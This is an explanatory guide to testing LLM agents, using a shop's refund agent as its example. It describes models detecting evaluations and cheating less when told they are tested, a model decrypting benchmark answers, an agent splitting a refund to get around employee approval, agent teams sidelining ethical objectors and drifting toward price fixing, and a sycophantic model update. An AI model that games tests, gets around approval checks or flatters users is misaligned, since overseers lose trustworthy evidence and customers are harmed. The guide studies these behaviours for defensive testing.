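Such an audit supports comparisons between models tested on the same scenarios and scored the same way. It can't show how often a model behaves badly in ordinary use, because auditors write the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also audited the model without the shop's prompt, tools and policy, so the shop still has to test its refund agent.

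### Models that recognise a test

All this evidence comes from tests, and a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The score was the chance that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families scored highest in its family.

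Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, because they asked the question directly and a model in ordinary use might never raise it. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not resemble any provider's traffic. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

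A model's output is a poor guide to whether it has detected a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) applied simple statistical probes to the internal calculations of six models whose weights are public. In every model, a probe separated test prompts from ordinary conversation better than chance. Yet when the researchers gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign that it had detected a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which responses would mention one.

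A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examined this with a *honeypot*, a task that offers an obvious chance to cheat. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of the other honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, a low cheating rate on honeypots would be weak evidence of how a model behaves on ordinary tasks.

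The effect can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use, and found that all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results a great deal. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose of the test. For example, a model that mistakes the evaluation for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning it would otherwise obey.

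Tests of ability can also go wrong. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, given questions that require difficult web searches, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers. Its score on those questions therefore did not measure how well it could search.

Applying test results to real use therefore assumes that the system behaves the same way in both. More runs cannot support this assumption, because they only measure behaviour in the test more precisely. A team also cannot adjust the score by a standard amount, since the error can go in either direction. Some evidence depends much less on this assumption. The refund agent's harness will hold a $250 refund whether or not the model treats the situation as a test. A measurement of how often the agent tells customers the truth about a mistake depends far more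 on the assumption, because the result is determined by how the model behaves.

Developers have responded by making tests more realistic, for example with working tools and material from real conversations. They also try to measure models' awareness of being tested. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. The article criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much, which readers need to know to interpret the audit.

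Another method is to alter the model's internal signals directly. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which suppressing a model's representation of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. Anthropic also asks its models to act the same way whether or not they think they are being tested, in the document that sets out their intended character. These measures have not solved the problem. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

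OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluations and real use, and a small company can do the same on a smaller scale. The refund agent's team can remove obvious clues from its tests, such as a customer named "Test User" or an order number of all zeros. After release, an employee can score a random sample of real conversations each week with the evaluation's rubric. If the agent succeeds in 90% of tests but only 80% of real conversations, the gap may come from a difference in the model's behaviour or in the mix of requests. Rerunning the real requests in the test environment would help to separate the two.

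## Finding behaviour that appears only in combination

Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the combined system that tests of its separate parts did not reveal. A system can go wrong even when every part is correct, because a test of one part checks how that part handles one input. Many of the results a shop cares about are totals, sequences or effects that build up over months, and no single part produces them.

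Emergent behaviour has three main sources. Parts of one system interact, for example when a tool's description leads the model to take a route that the harness's rules do not cover. A system also changes over long use, as its memory fills up or its provider updates the model. Finally, agents influence one another and the people they deal with. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) makes a similar distinction between behaviour that emerges from one agent with its tools and behaviour that emerges among several agents.

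*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes between known failures that become more or less common when agents are combined and new failures that no agent had alone. This distinction helps in choosing a test. Rerunning existing evaluations on the assembled system will show whether a known failure has become more common, but detecting a new failure requires writing a new check.

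### A $500 refund in three payments

A customer returns a $500 coffee machine and writes that she needs the money today. According to the refund tool's description, refunds above $200 wait for an employee. The refund agent therefore requests $180, $180 and $140 against the same order. Each amount is below the limit, so the harness pays all three without an employee seeing the refund.

The earlier checks don't catch this. The approval rule correctly allows any single refund up to $200, and no payment exceeds the amount charged. The outcome score also counts the run as a success, because the shop owed the customer $500 and paid it. The integration test with the kettle allowed exactly one refund, but that refund was too small to be worth splitting. The rule is meant to have an employee look at every large refund, but it only compares each payment with $200, so splitting a large refund into smaller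 payments avoids the review.

A check on the whole trajectory reveals the problem by adding up the payments on each order that no employee approved:

```
unapproved = [r for r in trace.calls("pay_refund") if not r.approved]
for order in {r.order for r in unapproved}:
    assert sum(r.amount for r in unapproved if r.order == order) <= 200
```

Here the total is $500, so the assertion fails. Testers can run this check on every saved trace without new model calls.

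The check finds a split only after the money has gone, so the repair belongs in the approval rule. The rule now needs to know how much the agent has already refunded on the order without approval:

```
status = "paid"
if unapproved_so_far + amount > 200:
    status = "held"
```

An engineer can test the new rule exactly, with a mock in place of the model:

| Earlier unapproved refunds on the order | New request | Correct response |
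|---|---|---|
| None | $180 | Pay it |
| $180 | $20 | Pay it |
| $180 | $20.01 | Hold it for an employee |
| $180 | $180 | Hold it for an employee |
| None, but $180 on another order | $180 | Pay it, if the limit applies to each order |

These tests take a fraction of a second, so the team can run them on every change to the code. The team should also keep counting blocked attempts in its evaluations, because the tests don't show how often the model tries to split a refund, and a model that works around one limit may work around another.

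A trace covers one conversation, but the shop could pay out the same $500 across several. The customer could ask for $180 today and $180 next week. She could also open two chats at once, so that both read a total of zero before either payment is recorded. If the shop adds an agent for delivery complaints, each agent might pay $180 and keep its own count. The harness therefore has to take the total from payment records that all conversations and agents share, and read and update it in a single step. Managers also have to decide whether the limit applies to an order, a customer or a period of time.

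### Interacting parts and long use

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a failure that appeared only when several parts interacted over a long session. On 26 March 2026, the company changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to delete the model's older reasoning from any session idle for more than an hour, so that the session would be cheaper to resume. The deletion should have happened once, but a bug repeated it on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

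The bug arose from the interaction between the harness's handling of the conversation, the company's API and the model's extended reasoning. It got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on 10 April.

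In hindsight, a simple test could have caught it. A tester could replace the system clock with a fake one, move it forward by 61 minutes, run several more turns, and check that the reasoning from the first turn after the break is still there on the third. A test that stopped one turn after the break would pass, because deleting the old reasoning at that point is correct.

A second change shows how instructions can interact. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions to limit the length of the model's replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no regression. Engineers later ran broader evaluations while removing the instructions one line at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop from this line. The company reports that the line hurt coding quality when combined with other changes to the prompt. Removing lines one at a time is a good way to find a harmful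 one, but it can miss two lines that do harm only together.

Failures that build up over long use need their own tests because ordinary evaluations reset the orders and the account before each run. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes on past cases and records that an employee once let a customer return a lamp without a receipt. Months later, the agent may treat that exception as a general rule. To find such a failure, the team has to run a long series of requests in order without clearing the notes. The whole series counts as one run in the statistics.

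### Interaction among agents

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled the best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems. They examined 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds in three categories: faults in the system's design, such as unclear roles; misalignment between agents, such as conflicting objectives; and poor checking of the result. Annotators applied the scheme consistently, with a kappa of 0.88. Two attempts at repair raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%, but many failures remained.

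The catalogue is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't show how many of these failures came from combining agents. An unclear instruction, for example, would cause trouble for a single agent too. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a practitioner cannot tell from a system's design which of the 14 failures to expect. It also cites research in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or outperformed a team at much lower cost.

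Another successor, *MAESTRO* (2026), found that failed runs often finish without any error signal. Its LLM judges also disagreed about why a run had failed. To find the cause, a team therefore needs the trace as well as a judge's opinion.

A controlled experiment can isolate the effect of combination by running the same model alone and in a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethical behaviour. Ten tasks required a consultancy proposal and were based on US federal agencies' actions against companies. The other two required software, one to recommend news, where false stories attracted more views, and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

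With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. An LLM judge rated the consultancy proposals on a seven-point ethics scale and scored the single agent 2.92 points higher. The single agent also refused the work more often, which raised its score, but without the refusals the gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also gave single agents higher scores, averaging 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams on a scale from 0 to 1.

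The transcripts suggest two causes. First, when a manager agent divided the work, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections ignored ethical concerns that were not in their instructions. Second, when some agents objected, the others ignored them and then stopped emailing them. Reviewers helped little. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

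The gap depended on the model and the task. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared in the sepsis task and in the consultancy tasks, where it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1. In the news task, single agents and teams both behaved better than before, but the gap stayed at 0.14. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no general gap. A better score for one agent is therefore weak evidence about a team. If the shop split its refund agent into one that talks to customers and another that pays, a warning about suspected fraud might never reach the agent that pays.

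Agents can also fail together through incompetence. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave two coding agents one feature each to add to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. Software then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. Across 652 tasks, pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features. In a smaller trial on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

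Messages reduced clashes between edits but did not significantly raise success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as if the partner would not carry it out. Another 32% involved broken promises, and 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions. This experiment and Shen and colleagues' both used models from 2025, so the effect sizes may be out of date. The method is still useful, and a team can apply it to its own system by giving the same work to one agent and to several.

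Agents with competing goals can also create unexpected risks. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 such risks in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. In one simulation, three agents sold identical goods for ten rounds and could message each other, but their instructions did not mention price fixing. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and in three of five when the agents also had a patient, reward-seeking persona. In another simulation, agents competed for cheap computing time, and in four of six trials the agent at the head of the queue used an optional rule to move an ally forward.

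These runs show that such behaviour can occur without instructions to collude, but they are too few to estimate how often it occurs or to show that the persona mattered. The 95% Wilson interval is 4% to 62% for one run in five, and 23% to 88% for three in five. Huang and colleagues also designed the rules to make alliances profitable, so a team should look first for places where its own rules reward alliances.

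### Interaction with people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting this behaviour.

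Users' reactions affected both the training and the test. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI then tried the new version on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. A measure that has shaped a system's behaviour is a poor independent check on it. The refund agent's team would make the same mistake if it tuned the agent on customers' satisfaction scores and then used those scores to decide whether the agent was too generous.

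### What researchers have studied

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 262 papers from 2019 to March 2026 on how to check systems that act over many steps. It describes five mismatches between classical testing and these systems.

| Mismatch | Classical assumption | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | The same test gives the same result | The same complaint can lead to different steps on each run |
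| Decomposition | Tests of parts, with a limited set of integration tests, support claims about the whole | Three permitted payments defeat the approval rule |
| Specification | Engineers can state requirements exactly | "Pass difficult cases to an employee" leaves room for judgement |
| Environment | Stable test conditions can stand in for real ones | Customers plead, lie and change their minds |
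| Temporal | A system that is correct at release stays correct | Stored notes and model updates change later decisions |

The research covers these problems unevenly. Mirto and colleagues assigned each paper one main subject, and 105 papers were about behaviour, 61 about safety, 47 about multiple agents, 35 about regulation and only 14 about change over time. Seven of those 14 date from before 2025 and seven from 2025 onwards, while the total across all subjects rose from 53 to 209. A team worried about changes over long use will therefore find few ready-made methods. Most of the multi-agent papers contribute benchmarks, and none contributes a method for detecting changes after release.

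These figures count papers and do not measure their quality. One reviewer chose which papers to include, and nearly half of those came only from the engineering database IEEE Xplore. When those papers are removed, still no subject has fewer papers than change over time, with 6 of 152. A second reviewer independently classified all 262 papers and put 10 under change over time, compared with 14 in the original classification. The shortage seems real, at least among the papers the searches found.

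### How many clean runs rule out a rare failure

Suppose a team runs the refund agent n times and never sees a split refund. If the true rate of splitting is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if a team sees no failures in n independent runs, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 runs without a failure, that bound is about 1 in 100. A bound of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. One failure in 30,000 runs would raise the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

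Other confidence levels use the same formula with a different number in place of 0.05. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control software, calculates that about 45 clean runs put the failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Testing is practical for fairly common failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that a failure rate of 1 in 100 requires 299 clean prompts, and that AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough. The number needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so testing alone soon becomes impractical for rare failures.

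The bound applies only to the kind of case the team ran. If 2% of the shop's requests are for more than $200, a random sample of 300 contains about six in which the agent has any reason to split a refund. Six clean runs are consistent with a splitting rate of up to 39% among large refunds. The team would learn far more from 300 different requests, all above $200. If those runs were clean, the rate would be below 1% of large refunds, or about 1 in 5,000 of all requests.

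The team also has to notice the failures. If its check catches only 60% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.6n), or 5/n, and 30,000 apparently clean runs support only a bound of 1 in 6,000. Adding up the payments on an order catches every split within that order, but an LLM judge may miss some.

A reported rate of 0% therefore means little without the number of runs and how the team chose them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by several AI developers and found that their counts measured different things. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula.

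The shop doesn't need 30,000 runs for the split refund, because the new approval rule blocks a split within an order whatever the model does, and a few exact tests check the rule. Large numbers of runs are more useful for failures that no such rule can prevent, such as giving a customer false information about the law.

### Simulation, shadow testing, staged release and monitoring

A team can look for unknown failures in four settings, which differ in how closely they resemble real use and in who suffers when something goes wrong.

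| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failures in staged situations, including dangerous ones and months of use compressed into hours | Whatever the simulated customers and services do not reproduce | No customers |
| Shadow testing | Trouble with real requests, data and traffic | Customers' reactions to the new version | No customers, if the new version cannot act |
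| Staged release | Real actions and real reactions | Failures that are rare or slow to develop | The first group of customers |
| Monitoring | Rare failures, gradual change and the effects of later updates | Failures that no measure or complaint picks up | Any customer, until someone notices |

Simulation is the only one of the four that lets a team safely watch a serious failure run its course. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling all the agents and their infrastructure as the organisation will deploy them and running them in a sandbox for many rounds. Failures among agents often take time to emerge and spread, so testing single questions and answers will not find them. For the refund agent, another language model could play a customer who returns every few days for a simulated year. The result depends on how well that model imitates customers, and the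 agent may recognise the simulation.

Shadow testing uses real requests instead of simulated ones. AWS recommends it for behaviour that a test environment cannot reproduce. But the customer replies to the old version, not the new one being tested. If the new version asks for a photograph of the damage and the old one doesn't, the customer's next message won't include one, and the shadow conversation stops making sense. Shadow tests are therefore better for checking single decisions than long conversations, and they cannot show how people adapt to a new agent.

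A staged release does show this, because some customers use the new version while the rest keep the old one. By the rule of three, a team needs about 3/p real requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure with rate p at least once, and on average three of those requests will fail. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month and sends 1% to the new version, it will need 30 months to have that chance of seeing a failure that affects 1 request in 1,000. The first stage of a release therefore reveals mainly common failures, and it should come after tests for severe ones.

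The speed of a release also matters. OpenAI's April 2025 update reached all users within two days of the first release. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began rolling back to the old version, which took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, provided that somebody was measuring the right thing. Anthropic has since promised gradual releases and "soak periods", which give problems time to appear, for changes to Claude Code that might make the model less capable. For example, a bug that appears only after an hour of inactivity won't show up in a trial where everyone works without a break.

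Monitoring continues after everyone has the new version, and it is the only one of these methods that covers unplanned changes. Badagi and colleagues treat consistently high scores over several weeks as much stronger evidence than a single good result, partly because a provider can update a model without the customer's knowledge. But general measures can be hard to interpret. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Its three faulty changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline.

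Monitoring works better when a team knows exactly what should never happen. A nightly search of the payment records for orders with more than $200 in unapproved refunds would find a split refund by the next morning, no matter which agents paid it or in which conversations.

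## Dividing the testing budget among the layers

A team has to divide money, machine time and people's attention among the layers, whose costs differ greatly. An exact test of the refund agent's $200 limit costs almost nothing to run, while a set of multi-agent simulations can cost over a thousand dollars. Studies of existing projects show where developers put their effort, but not whether they divided it well.

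### What developers test

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 open-source frameworks for building agents and 439 applications built with them. An automated search found 15,964 test functions in the frameworks and 110,891 in the applications. The researchers read samples of 377 and 382 tests, respectively, and recorded which part of the system each one checked.

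| Part tested | Framework tests | Application tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and other resources, such as parsers and databases | 29.7% | about 39% |
| The model's planning and reasoning | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| Prompts | about 1% | about 1% |

According to the study's abstract, tools and workflows receive over 70% of testing effort. In the detailed results, the share is that high only for applications, and only when two more groups are included: outputs and logs, and limits such as timeouts and guardrails. The four groups together account for 65% of framework tests and 75.6% of application tests. The shares for tools and for the model change little when measured in lines of test code instead of test functions.

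In older machine-learning projects, tests of the model take up 24–30% of the effort. The lower share for agents is partly reasonable, because most teams rent their model from a provider and cannot fix it. The share for prompts, about 1%, is harder to justify, because teams write their own prompts and a provider's update can break a prompt without any change to the code. That share represents only about four tests in each sample, so its exact size is uncertain, but it is clearly small.

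Hasan and colleagues suggest that developers prefer to test parts they can control and observe. Framework developers complain in public discussions about tests that fail at random, and often replace the model with a mock to prevent this. Only 1.1% of the sampled application tests, and none of the framework tests, used DeepEval, which scores output with an LLM judge. The ten frameworks with the most GitHub stars differed significantly from the others only in checking the calls made to a mock more often.

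Ten applications contain about 70% of all the application tests, and the study sampled in proportion to size, so the application percentages mostly describe those ten. The study also counts test functions rather than runs or money spent, so a function that sends 500 tasks to a live model counts the same as one that checks a date format.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, counted projects instead of tests. They reviewed the May 2026 code of 157 open-source agents, each with at least 100 GitHub stars.

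| Kind of testing | Projects that had any |
|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Tests of security or safety | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or red teaming | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt injection or similar attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

The two studies are compatible, because half of the projects can have some kind of evaluation even if evaluations make up a tiny share of all tests. Gemini-CLI, for example, has evaluations that check whether the agent picks the expected tools and hands over subtasks properly. The worst gap is in testing for attacks. Dai and colleagues found that 97.8% of projects where untrusted content could steer the agent had no test for it. They counted only whether a kind of test existed, so one forgotten script counts as much as a suite that runs every night. They also did not measure how well their reviewers agreed.

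The third study, *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025), is weak evidence about professional teams because it covers students. In a third-year university course, 21 teams each built an application around a language model, and the researchers analysed 99 individual reports on the testing. Students most often explored the application by hand with a goal in mind. Unplanned manual testing was the next most common approach, and fewer teams wrote automated unit or integration tests.

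The students knew automated testing was an option because the course had taught it and graded them on it. Some wrote that automated tests were unreliable because the model's replies changed. Yet many of the bugs they reported were ordinary, such as a program that could not parse the model's reply or passed the wrong values to it. A mock of the model could have exposed those bugs repeatably and with little effort.

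### What repositories cannot show

Manual testing leaves no test file, so a study of public code would miss most of what these students did. It would also miss any evaluations that companies run on a hosted service or keep private because the test requests contain customers' data. Dai and colleagues add that repositories do not show provider-side controls or settings that exist only in the deployed product, and that closed-source agents may differ from open ones.

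The search method also affects the count. Hasan and colleagues counted only Python functions whose names began with "test_", in files whose names began the same way. This would miss the many evaluations that consist of a data file of cases and a script with some other name. Dai and colleagues found this arrangement in Alibaba's DeepResearch agent.

The 5% and 1% are therefore shares of the unit tests that developers publish, not of what other teams spend. They are still a useful warning, because a team that copied its tests from public projects would have very few for prompts.

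### A wide base or an inverted pyramid

Besides being cheap, exact tests can create a rare situation on purpose. For example, an amount written as text, such as "1,250.00", can get past a carelessly written approval rule. If the model writes an amount this way in 1 request out of 5,000, a set of 200 whole-task runs has only a 4% chance of including a case, while a test with a mocked reply includes one every time.

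Most projects also have plenty left to do at the base layer, so spending more there would still help. In the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, existing tests missed about two-thirds of the faults planted in model-dependent code.

The argument for inverting the pyramid starts from the failures that exact tests cannot detect. Suppose an engineer rewrites the refund agent's prompt to sound friendlier, and the agent begins to give in to insistent customers. No code has changed, so 10,000 exact tests would all pass. If the success rate falls from 90% to 80%, comparing 200 whole-task runs of each version would detect the drop about 88% of the time. The quality losses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues documented went undetected in the same way.

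Each argument is correct about its own kind of failure, but neither is enough to decide how to divide a testing budget. The team has to consider what the next check would add. If it has 2,000 exact tests and no evaluation of its prompts, 50 test cases for the main prompt will probably reveal more than another 2,000 exact tests. If it runs whole tasks every hour but has never sent its harness a forged approval, it should write an exact test for that today.

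Each kind of check also yields less new information as the team runs more of it. Going from 200 runs to 400 doubles the cost but narrows the confidence interval by only about 30%. The team might learn more by spending the extra $100 on 200 requests of a kind it has never tried.

### Where 70/20/10 comes from

Many teams want a fixed ratio, and the usual one, 70% unit tests, 20% integration tests and 10% end-to-end tests, comes from Google. *How Google Tests Software* (James Whittaker, Jason Arbon and Jeff Carollo, 2012) gives 70/20/10 as a starting rule for small, medium and large tests. Mike Wacker repeated it in 2015 on Google's testing blog, in *Just Say No to More End-to-End Tests*, as a good first guess that each team would need to adjust. *Software Engineering at Google* (2020) instead recommends a split of roughly 80/15/5, measured as percentages of test cases.

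All three present the numbers as rules of thumb drawn from experience with conventional software. The studies of agent projects don't support a ratio either, because none of them compares failure rates under different mixes of tests.

A ratio of test cases also means little once a team repeats its runs. Suppose the refund agent has 900 exact and integration tests and 100 whole-task requests. Whole tasks make up 10% of runs if each request runs once, but 47% if each runs eight times to measure consistency, even though the team has written no new tests. A team could also meet the 70/20/10 target by running the same easy whole-task request 100 times.

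### Stopping early

Repeated runs are the main expense, and *AgentAssay*, a March 2026 paper, proposes ways to reduce it. The paper estimates that checking 50 scenarios with 100 runs each would cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming $5 to $15 a run for complex agents using the most capable models. Another example in the paper assumes $0.15 a run, at which the same check would cost $750. In the paper's own experiments, 100 runs cost $0.29 on average. A team should therefore measure the price of its own runs before deciding that statistical testing is too expensive.

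*Sequential testing*, a method the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, can reduce the number of test runs. The team checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough, rather than fixing the number of runs in advance. The method's stopping limits account for this repeated checking.

Suppose a 90% success rate is acceptable for the refund agent and 80% is not. The team accepts a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

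- Each success changes the score by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) ≈ −0.118.
- Each failure changes it by ln(0.2 ÷ 0.1) ≈ +0.693.
- The agent passes when the score reaches ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −2.25.
- The agent fails when the score reaches ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) ≈ +2.89.

A failure counts for more than a success because the bad agent is twice as likely as the good one to fail but only slightly less likely to succeed. An agent passes after twenty successes in a row and fails after five failures in a row. A single failure cancels about six successes, so an agent that fails once needs 26 runs to pass.

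By Wald's formulas, the test takes about 54 runs on average whether the true success rate is 90% or 80%. A fixed test of the same requirement needs about 101, so the saving is a little under half. *AgentAssay* gives 52 and 34 runs for this example, but the 34 does not follow from the paper's own formula. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time would pass after about 24 runs on average. The test takes longest when the true rate is about 85%, averaging roughly 80 runs, and a single test can take many more. The team should set a maximum in advance and treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive.

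The paper's headline saving of 78% comes from an experiment in which sequential tests stopped after 22 runs, compared with 100 for a fixed test. Every run passed, so each sequential test stopped as soon as it could pass an agent. With some failures, the saving would have been smaller. The experiment also included no deliberate regression, so it does not show how reliably the method catches one. The paper describes experiments with deliberate regressions as still in preparation.

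The evidence is also narrow in scope. A single author tested three kinds of agent, for online shopping, customer support and writing code. The tasks were short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model, and the study did not include agents that take hundreds of steps. The mathematics of sequential testing is well established, but the 78% figure is a poor forecast for a different agent.

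A test that stops after 20 requests may not include any involving a sale item or a missing receipt, and the formulas don't account for this. The team has to draw the requests in random order, or the result will depend on whichever kind comes first. Sequential testing is best for a quick decision about one change, alongside regular runs of a full set of requests.

*AgentAssay* also tries to get more information from each run. It reduces a trace to a list of numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what the run cost, and tests whether the whole list has shifted. This "behavioural fingerprint" could reveal that the refund agent has started looking up every order twice, even if customers still get the right refunds.

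The paper reports that fingerprints detected 86% of behavioural changes and pass-or-fail tests detected none. But the success rate stayed at 100%, so the pass-or-fail tests had no drop to detect, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well they work. A change in a fingerprint may be harmless or even an improvement, so someone has to review what changed.

### Reusing stored traces

The paper's most striking claim is a 100% saving from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent again, though this is possible only for some questions.

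| Question | Are stored traces enough? |
|---|---|
| Which tools and paths have past runs used? | Yes |
| Did any past run break a stated rule? | Yes |
| Do related requests, such as two wordings of one complaint, get consistent results? | Yes, if the store contains matching pairs |
| Would the scoring notice a planted fault? | Partly |
| Is the new version worse than the old one? | No, the new version needs live runs |
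| Is the new version good enough to release? | No, but stored traces can answer part of the question |

A new version of an agent has no traces until somebody runs it, so stored data cannot show that yesterday's prompt change made the agent worse. Stored traces of the old version can serve as the baseline, which cuts the cost of the comparison by about half because only the new version has to be run.

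One calculation in the paper reduces the cost of a check from $750 to $11.10 by combining all its methods. Under its assumptions, 35 of the 50 scenarios use only stored traces, so the new version would not be tested live on them. Most runs in the other 15 use a cheaper model that tends to behave like the real one, so the team would rely on the cheaper model to fail in the same way as the expensive one.

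Stored traces are still very good value when they contain the evidence a question needs. When the refund agent's team thinks of a new rule, it can search months of past conversations for violations before paying for new runs.

### A monthly budget for the refund agent

Suppose the shop has added a second agent for delivery complaints, and the team makes 60 changes a month. With invented prices, component evaluations cost $5 per change, a set of 200 whole-task runs costs $100, and a set of 300 simulations with both agents costs $1,500. The team could run the whole-task set on every change or once a night, with weekly simulations in either case. The totals assume a month of 30 nights and four weekly simulation sets.

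| Check | Every-change plan | Nightly plan |
|---|---|---|
| Exact unit and integration tests | Every change, almost free | Every change, almost free |
| Component evaluations | 60 × $5 = $300 | 60 × $5 = $300 |
| Whole-task runs | 60 × $100 = $6,000 | 30 × $100 = $3,000 |
| Multi-agent simulations | 4 × $1,500 = $6,000 | 4 × $1,500 = $6,000 |
| **Total** | **$12,300** | **$9,300** |

The shape of this budget depends on whether one measures it by money or by number of runs. The nightly plan spends 65% of its money on simulations, 32% on whole tasks and 3% on component evaluations, which is an inverted pyramid. But if the team runs 1,000 exact tests on every change, they account for 60,000 of the month's 67,200 tests, whole-task runs and simulations, so the same plan has a very wide base by number.

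The nightly plan saves $3,000 a month but finds some faults up to a day later. Suppose a change goes live at once and lowers the success rate by ten percentage points. If the shop handles 10,000 requests a month, a day's delay means about 33 more failed requests, or about $670 at an invented cost of $20 each. The every-change plan would therefore have to prevent four or five such days a month to repay its extra cost. If releases wait for the nightly result, no customer is affected, and the delay takes up only the team's time.

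Nightly runs also make it harder to tell which change affected the score. An average night covers two changes, so running one extra set for $100 on a version with only one of them will usually show which was responsible. After a day with eight changes, it might take three extra sets. If one change raises the success rate by five points and another lowers it by five, the nightly score stays the same and the team unknowingly keeps the harmful change.

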